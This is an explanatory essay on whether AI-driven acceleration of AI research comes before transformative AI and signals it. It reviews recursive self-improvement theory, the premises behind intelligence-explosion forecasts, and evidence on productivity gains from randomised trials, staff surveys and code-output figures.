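# Does AI research uplift come before transformative AI, and does it predict it?

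## Background: how AI research feeds back into AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but since about 2023 AI has begun to do some of it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes this change at the company, which makes the Claude models. Staff at first copied snippets of code from a chatbot, later let the model edit whole files, and now delegate hours of work to agents, which are models that run code and act on their own. Research uplift is how much more AI research people do because they use AI.

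Some forecasters argue that AI research uplift is the best early sign of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution's. They expect the uplift to compound, because better models help to build still better models, and they expect AI developers to notice it before the rest of the economy does.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a category that tracked how much AI matters to the world, so he defined it by AI's consequences and set aside questions such as machine consciousness.

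That leaves much to judgement, so he added a longer version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. This is mostly a looser standard than artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that is superhuman in one important science but has little ability elsewhere might qualify.

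Most people who read the definition of transformative AI took it to mean something smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To correct them, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. He also noted in a footnote that developments may more or less lock in such an impact long before anyone can see it, as was perhaps true of the industrial revolution by 1810. This makes forecasting harder, because the decisive development and its visible effects could be decades apart, and a sign that comes well before the effects may still come after the development. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes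 the related complaint that it remains far from obvious what would count as change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### Where progress in AI comes from

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, which can last for months, computers adjust those numbers until the function does well on a very large set of examples. The finished model's capability depends on the computing power used in the run ("compute"), the data, and the algorithms, which loosely means the methods that turn compute and data into capability.

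*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates of how fast training compute, algorithms and data are improving. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the gain in capability comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. The estimates vary a good deal. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, counting only pretraining, the first long stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In 2026, Ho estimated that it falls to a tenth each year when all stages of training are counted. There are hardly any public figures for data, and even the boundary between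 data and algorithms is disputed. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

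### What AI researchers do

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. A typical project might start with an idea, such as a new way to filter the training text. Someone writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the change helps, it may go into the next full-size training run.

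Small training runs use a lot of compute in total. Josh You of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, meaning training that never directly reaches a public product, and 10% went to final training runs. Even if a model has good ideas and writes code quickly, researchers still need chips to test those ideas.

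Some research work is easier to hand over to AI than other work. At Anthropic, a new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic, which is assessing its own product, says Claude can now work out the method when people supply the goal, and that it matches or beats skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It remains much weaker at choosing goals.

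The debate often refers to two measures of general capability. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of the most advanced AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, though it may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a person would. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and one point above its immediate predecessor. Doubling a model's training compute goes with a rise of about four and a half points, according to the slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's data. They warn that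 both measures have flaws.

### The loop

If AI can do AI research, the output of that research becomes one of its inputs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this as a chain in which each AI system creates the next, and each is somewhat better at AI research than the one before. The generation time is how long it takes an improved system to produce its successor. Partial cases go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022, researchers used AI to find a faster way of multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that neural networks run on.

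Most technologies have helped to improve themselves, so the important question is how strong this feedback is. Economists express that strength as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5.

In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop has two steps. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models speed up the discovery of further improvements. The strength of the loop is the product of the two steps' elasticities. In an invented example, 1% more efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.5%, so the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, either because they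 open up further ideas or because they have used up the easy ones. If this adds 0.3, the total is 0.7, and each 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.7%. The pace then grows more slowly than efficiency itself, so each percentage gain takes longer than the last. If gains in capability sped up discovery twice as much, the loop's strength would rise to 0.8 and the total to 1.1, and each percentage gain would come sooner than the last, even with the same researchers and chips.

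The threshold of one is the dividing line for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. But elasticities can change. A shortage of human judgement, experimental compute or good data could weaken a step in the loop and end the acceleration. In a second, slower loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data.

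### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

All this is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but writers use the term for quite different things. METR's research note on the economists' paper sorts these uses by how much each requires. Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark require full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor.

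Ord is among those who define recursive self-improvement broadly. He includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Clark now uses the term in two senses. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI laboratories get a compounding boost to their productivity.

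People also disagree about what improves. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* contrasts an "easy" kind, where AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better systems, with a "hard" kind, where a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that the technical literature uses terms such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" for both a model that revises its own answer and a system that conducts AI research.

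So one person can say that recursive self-improvement has arrived and another that it is years away, even if they agree on the facts. Self-sustaining acceleration is a better term for forecasting because it focuses on the point in dispute, which is whether progress would keep speeding up by itself. This could happen with a fixed number of people still in the loop, and full automation would not guarantee it, because progress could still slow if each new idea were enough harder to find than the last. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Rapid or even accelerating progress under those conditions does not prove that the loop sustains itself, because the growth in staff and chips could explain it.

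An intelligence explosion is an even stronger notion. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This happens in some equations, but Ord points out that perhaps nobody in the field expects it to happen in the world.

### History of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided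 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes that proviso along with Good's forecast that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong. The argument has held up better, but it does not justify the word "unquestionably", because Good showed that a better machine could follow without showing that each step would be as large or as quick as the one before.

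Much of the later work tries to fill that gap. Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil around the turn of the century, wrote down differential equations for the process, which Ord describes as a little-known literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and may have coined it, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In 2008 he argued, according to the summary in LessWrong's rerun of his post, that a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or explode when turned on itself, and is very unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace. The partial automation of the past few years looks like a case between those two extremes, although a defender could reply that people still do part of the work, so the process has yet to run on itself alone.

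In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise that Good had left unstated and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paragraph and reframes the problem in terms of returns, or how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

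Economists already had tools for that question. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, ideas become harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added AI-driven automation to growth theory and derived the conditions under which growth would accelerate. They distinguished growth rates that rise without limit from output that becomes infinite in finite time. Good had thought an intelligence explosion unquestionable, but in this analysis it depended on parameter values. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, an early formal model of how fast a takeoff might go, brought the analysis closer to the way companies build AI.

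Models from 2025 and 2026 examine different parts of the loop. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could drive runaway progress once AI can replace any remote research worker at an AI company, and Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether a shortage of experimental compute would prevent it. In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled a network of research sectors whose innovations spill over into one another, and added the loop through the wider economy. Charles Jones stressed "weak links", the tasks that resist automation and hold back everything that depends on them. Ord added the generation time, the time each turn of the loop takes, which must shrink rapidly towards zero for capability to shoot up towards infinity. Cunningham and colleagues allowed for AI that gets better at improving algorithms without getting equally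 better at other work in the economy. They also estimated the loop's strength. Their calculation, which they call very rough, puts it below the self-sustaining threshold for now, but rising.

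## The argument and the premises it rests on

The forecasting argument combines three claims about research uplift: that it comes before transformative AI, that it compounds, and that it predicts transformative AI. These claims depend on different facts, so uplift could come first without ever compounding.

### The case as its holders make it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They describe a loop in which better AI adds to the research workforce, which then builds still better AI. They think AI may contribute more to its own successor than earlier technologies that helped to improve themselves. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance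 speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

To show that the effect could be large, they estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Allowing for error, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million.

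The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, which may be wrong. Eth and Davidson consider this problem in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the first such systems had to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the computing power required to fall soon afterwards.

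Eth and Davidson argue that progress speeds up in stages. It quickens before AI can do the whole job, because researchers can concentrate on the tasks that only people can do. Once AI can replace any remote research worker at an AI company, the workforce suddenly becomes much larger. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guess that the doubling time might drop to a month or two once the workforce expands this way.

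That jump happens once. Whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above one, and more time if r is below one. Chan and colleagues calculate from current central estimates that AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at its current value and nothing else slowed progress.

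They do not claim that this has begun. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the gains are still below the self-sustaining threshold, and they expect the gap to narrow. Eth and Davidson are two of the paper's 22 authors, so it is less independent of earlier work than the number of authors might suggest.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argued for watching productivity inside AI companies in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Benchmark scores are easy to collect, but they overstate how well models do messy real work. Even a perfect score on the benchmarks of the time would not have convinced her that a model was a threat to the world. She would rather know whether the companies are making discoveries faster than before, which she called "a very late but also very clear signal".

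Uplift can be both the best early sign and a "late" one. Discovery may speed up inside a company well before most effects reach the economy, but by the time the company can measure the acceleration, it is already under way. Cotra would also track the share of pull requests (proposals to add code to a shared codebase) that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, because she reasons that work can only go so fast if people have to review and approve everything. Companies may keep such figures private, so outsiders may not see the sign early even if it appears early.

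On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses three thresholds to describe how automated research could lead to change in the physical world. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow it more than removing all the people, and supremacy when it would do better without the people. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors would stand idle without farmers. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, and guesses that parity would take another couple of years and supremacy up to a year more. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including robotics, mining and chip-making, from far less data, and so take over the production of AI hardware as well.

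Her dates are guesses, though she has a good forecasting record. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that she came third among forecasters who tried to predict how AI capabilities would advance during 2025. Her recent errors have been to underestimate how fast AI would advance. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

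Other forecasters now use evidence from inside AI companies as she recommended. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that many people reconsidered their timelines in late 2026 after METR reported from inside Anthropic, and complains that the companies' own statements should have persuaded them months earlier. One of these forecasters was Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, who expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano 2026).

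### The six premises

The argument rests on six premises.

1. AI takes over AI research earlier than most other work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it, and they know their own workflows better than anyone else does. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* takes the opposite view, that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers.

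2. AI developers put their own systems to use quickly. A company can give a new model to its researchers almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code went from a few percent to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026.

3. Faster tasks lead to faster AI progress. Task speed-up is how much faster someone finishes a given piece of work with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress itself, and it may be much smaller. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

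4. Returns to research effort are high enough for the gains to compound. This means that r is above one and stays there for a while. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use are above one in all three of the research fields they cover, but in two of them the range of uncertainty extends below one.

5. The process works without more chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Epoch AI thinks a runaway based on software alone is unlikely, because research probably needs experiments as well as ideas.

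6. Faster AI research produces broadly capable AI, which changes the economy. Either half of this could fail. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, and that even generally superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators.

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could slow the loop, and these bear mainly on premises 3 to 5. Tasks that resist automation threaten premise 3, as do slow processes such as long training runs. Diminishing returns threaten premise 4, and limits on computing power threaten premise 5.

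They support premise 3 with a thought experiment. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so a much larger and faster workforce might speed it up. But the gain from adding researchers may be much smaller than the loss from removing them. In Cotra's farming example, food output would fall to nothing without farmers, but ten times as many farmers with the same land and tractors would not grow ten times as much food. If chips limit AI research as land limits farming, progress could depend heavily on researchers and still gain little from having millions more of them.

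### Which conclusion depends on which premise

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Uplift comes first | Early automation of AI research (1) and fast adoption by developers (2) |
| Uplift compounds | Faster tasks leading to faster progress (3), high enough returns (4), and no need for more chips (5) |
| Uplift predicts transformative AI by helping to cause it | Faster tasks leading to faster progress (3) and broad effects on the economy (6), plus either compounding or a large enough one-off speed-up |

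If premise 1 is false and AI automates most ordinary jobs first, the loop could still start later, compound and transform the economy. But uplift would be of little use as an early warning, because large job losses would already have made AI's effects obvious. Epoch AI expects something like this, with several disruptive waves of automation before any explosive growth. However, it is discussing the full replacement of researchers, and its worked example is the medical scientist, who handles tissue samples and toxic materials. AI could speed up much of the work at an AI company well before it could replace the staff, so uplift could still come first even if full automation did not.

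Slow adoption by AI developers could also reverse the ordering. If they took years to reorganise their research around a new model, a bank or a software firm might benefit from it before they did. Each turn of the loop would also take longer, which would delay any compounding but not rule it out.

Without premise 3, uplift could be early and large but unimportant. Engineers might finish their code in a tenth of the time and then wait for chips to run the experiment, so task speed-up would be high but the progress multiplier would be close to one. Uplift would still come first, but it couldn't compound or bring transformative AI closer, because both depend on faster progress. Some experts expect roughly this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes a division between observers who expect rapid acceleration and others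 who see AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

If premise 4 fails, progress does not keep accelerating, but it may still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software capacity after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings make AI software about 30 times better in a little under a year, before progress slows substantially. They estimate very roughly that leading AI systems now improve by a similar factor each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. In their example, all of the improvement comes from software and starts from systems that can already do AI research unaided.

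So uplift could help bring about transformative AI without compounding. The further away transformative AI is when the one-off speed-up happens, the larger the speed-up must be. If transformative AI were two years away at the old pace, a fivefold speed-up would bring it within five months. If it were thirty years away, the same speed-up would fade with most of the work still to be done.

The speed-up could also be too small to matter much. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball assumes that AI companies will soon automate much of their research, and asks what would follow. He starts from a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency already improves by about 400% a year. Ten times as many researchers might raise that to 4,000%, though Ball thinks this unlikely. If people have already been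 finding most of the practical gains, automation might raise it only to 800%, or even 480%, which is a progress multiplier of 1.2. In that last case, uplift would have come first, but its effect on research would be too small to predict much.

If premise 5 were false, better software could speed up progress only until researchers ran short of chips for their experiments. Epoch AI points out that AI could help to supply more chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably more widely. The gains might still compound, but through factories, power stations and customers' spending. Uplift would still be an early sign, and it might come longer before transformative AI because factories take time to build. But outsiders could observe the later stages, so figures from inside the laboratories would matter less.

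Finally, if premise 6 is false, uplift could come first and compound and still be of little help in forecasting when the economy will change. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Cotra says that if a leading company automated its research, it would be extremely important to ask how good AI was at everything else. But unlike Narayanan, she thinks AI could go from fairly harmless to extremely powerful within a year or two of that point.

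### Two reasons uplift could predict transformative AI

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it, because low air pressure causes both. Research uplift could predict transformative AI because the two share a cause, as with the barometer and the storm, or because uplift helps bring about transformative AI.

Chan and colleagues, Eth and Davidson, and Cotra all rely on the causal reading, in which AI speeds up AI research and so makes transformative AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. This reading requires premises 3 and 6, and a speed-up that is large enough or lasts long enough.

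On the common-cause reading, capable models produce both the uplift and the later change. A model that can plan a week's work, find its own mistakes and use unfamiliar software will save an AI researcher time and will also be useful to an accountant. The uplift appears first if AI companies adopt the model first, and the wider effects follow as other employers catch up. This reading doesn't require a feedback loop. Uplift would still be a sign of what was coming even if all further progress came from human researchers and bigger data centres, with r far below one. Nor does the reading require premise 3, because a task speed-up would be evidence of a capable model even if it never made AI progress faster.

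This reading does require that the abilities useful in AI research carry over to other work. Epoch AI gives a good reason to think they do. It argues that AI able to do a researcher's whole job would need such broad abilities that it could do most other jobs as well. Epoch AI concludes that those other jobs will be automated first, but the order also depends on how quickly each employer adopts the technology. If AI companies adopt it years before hospitals and banks, uplift can come first even though the underlying abilities are general.

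These abilities may carry over less well to other work if developers train models specifically for AI research. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent can quickly test a change to an AI system, whereas progress in a field such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Models could therefore become excellent AI researchers while improving much less at other work. Uplift would then be a misleading sign of transformative AI on the common-cause reading, but it could still be a good sign on the causal reading if the specialised models went on to build more general ones.

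The two readings also imply different outcomes if a company sold its models but stopped using them in its own research. Transformative AI would arrive later if uplift is a cause, but the date would hardly change if uplift is only a symptom. In the second case, forecasters would lose a source of information, but they could turn to direct measures of capability, such as METR's time horizon, which might even give earlier notice. Still, as Cotra argues, productivity inside AI companies reflects real work and is harder to dismiss than a test score.

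Both effects could operate at once, and if economic change followed a rise in uplift, we could not tell from that which was responsible. The amount of warning depends on which effect is stronger. Cotra, who has the causal process in mind, imagines 6, 12 or 18 months between a clear alarm and radical superintelligence. If uplift is mainly a symptom of capable models, the warning lasts as long as the rest of the economy takes to adopt them, which could be many years.

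## What research uplift means and what has been measured

If a company reports that AI has made its researchers four times as productive, the figure might describe one coding task, a researcher's whole job, or the pace at which the company's models improve. The same AI tools can give a different number for each, so it helps to distinguish the three measures.

Task speed-up is how many times faster someone completes a single task with AI. For example, an engineer who takes two hours over a job that would have taken eight has a task speed-up of 4. The research-effort multiplier is broader, and is the factor by which AI raises a developer's total research effort, counting people, AI labour and experiments together. The progress multiplier is broader still, and is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole.

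The forecasting argument depends on the progress multiplier, but nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Most published figures are instead about single tasks, people's own estimates of their output, or amounts of code.

### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose AI makes researchers four times faster at half of their work and no faster at the rest. Work that used to fill an eight-hour day now takes five hours, one for the half that AI speeds up and four for the rest. Output per researcher rises by a factor of 8/5, or 1.6. Even if AI did that half instantly, output per researcher would only double.

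This step assumes that "half" refers to researchers' time before they had AI. It also assumes that the fourfold speed-up accounts for the time they spend instructing the AI and checking its work, and that they spend the hours they save on the same mix of tasks.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so 1.6 times the output per researcher does not mean 1.6 times the research effort. Economists often combine inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If the power for labour is one third and the other inputs stay the same, research effort rises by a factor of 1.6^(1/3), or about 1.17.

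Cunningham and colleagues take the one third from a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A share of spending can be used as the power only if the company divides its budget to get the most research for its money. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce chips, and that running the AI takes no chips away from experiments.

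Better software is only one source of AI progress. Suppose it accounts for 46% of the growth in capability and larger training runs account for the other 54%. If 17% more research effort makes software improve 17% faster, and training runs grow as before, the progress multiplier is 0.54 + 0.46 × 1.17, or about 1.08. This calculation ignores duplicated work and describes the pace only at the moment AI arrives, before the extra discoveries have made later ones harder or easier to find.

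Software's share is roughly 46% if algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and capability responds equally to both. Those rates are within the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, software's share rises to about 60% and AI speeds up progress by about 10% instead of 8%.

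The power for labour matters more. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that it could be 0.55, which would raise the research-effort multiplier in this example to about 1.3 and the progress multiplier to 1.14. In each version, a fourfold speed-up on half the work speeds up progress only modestly, because every step also depends on something that AI has not made faster.

### Randomised trials of task speed-up

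A randomised trial can measure how long similar work takes without AI, so researchers don't have to guess. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers thought AI made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The models they used are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about uplift today. But the developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be cautious about any figure that relies on self-reports.

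METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. From August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones listed more than 800 tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), a task speed-up of about 1.2. The new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect.

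The true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made the selection worse. Other participants ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

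METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports the result more firmly, as a speed-up of probably about 20%, but that figure fits only the returning developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis on a discussion forum, puts the speed-up across the whole sample at about 6%, with effects between 5% and 25% depending on the context.

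Such trials get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. Both trials covered work on open-source projects, so they are only indirect evidence about research at an AI company.

### What technical staff report

Surveys are easier to run, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Suppose the researcher in the worked example still spends four hours a day on the kind of work that AI makes four times faster, so she now produces four times as much of it. Without AI, that work would have taken her 16 hours, and the rest of her day's work another four. She can truthfully say that she does 20 hours of work in eight, a speed-up of 2.5. But she would never have bothered with some kinds of the extra work before. If both kinds of work count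 equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, the value of her output has only doubled. On her old mix of tasks, her speed-up would be 1.6.

METR (2026) tried to separate value from speed in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Its example is an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which would take far longer to build by hand than with AI but may not matter much to the project. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

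The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median answer on speed was 3 times. The median answers to one of the value questions were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures are closest to output per researcher, so converting them would still require the second and third steps.

The sample is a weak point. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them,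 and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Staff at Anthropic report larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. This is the fourfold gain in the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of a new model. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the dashboards. People may still have misjudged their own speed, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

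Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in a February 2026 risk report, and judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

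Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a far lower estimate. The author's best guess, held with low confidence, is that AI makes Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast in research engineering. The author also thinks that employees who had considered the question in detail would answer closer to 1.5 than 4.

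The median of four from Anthropic's staff is at least twice what METR's respondents reported for value, and only slightly above what they reported for speed. This suggests that some of Anthropic's staff were thinking about how fast they finish tasks when they answered. Anthropic's staff may well also gain more than METR's respondents, since they work at the company that makes the tools and many of METR's respondents were academics.

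### Amounts of code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's memory. The most analyzed figure is the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's engineers merge per day. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The choice of baseline probably matters little, because code per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that staff would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would not have paid someone for four years to make these fixes, so they were probably worth much less to the company than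 four years of an engineer's time.

Kwa estimates how an eightfold increase in code might affect output per researcher. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is worth as much as it was then, and that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. With a Cobb-Douglas function, output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate of output per researcher depends little on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. The estimate is about 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 3.07 if it is a good one. The two are close because both have to fit the same eightfold rise in code. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive.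 If code is a good substitute, they will have spent nearly all their time coding, and each hour would need to be only about four times as productive.

The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4, and estimated output per researcher to about 2.

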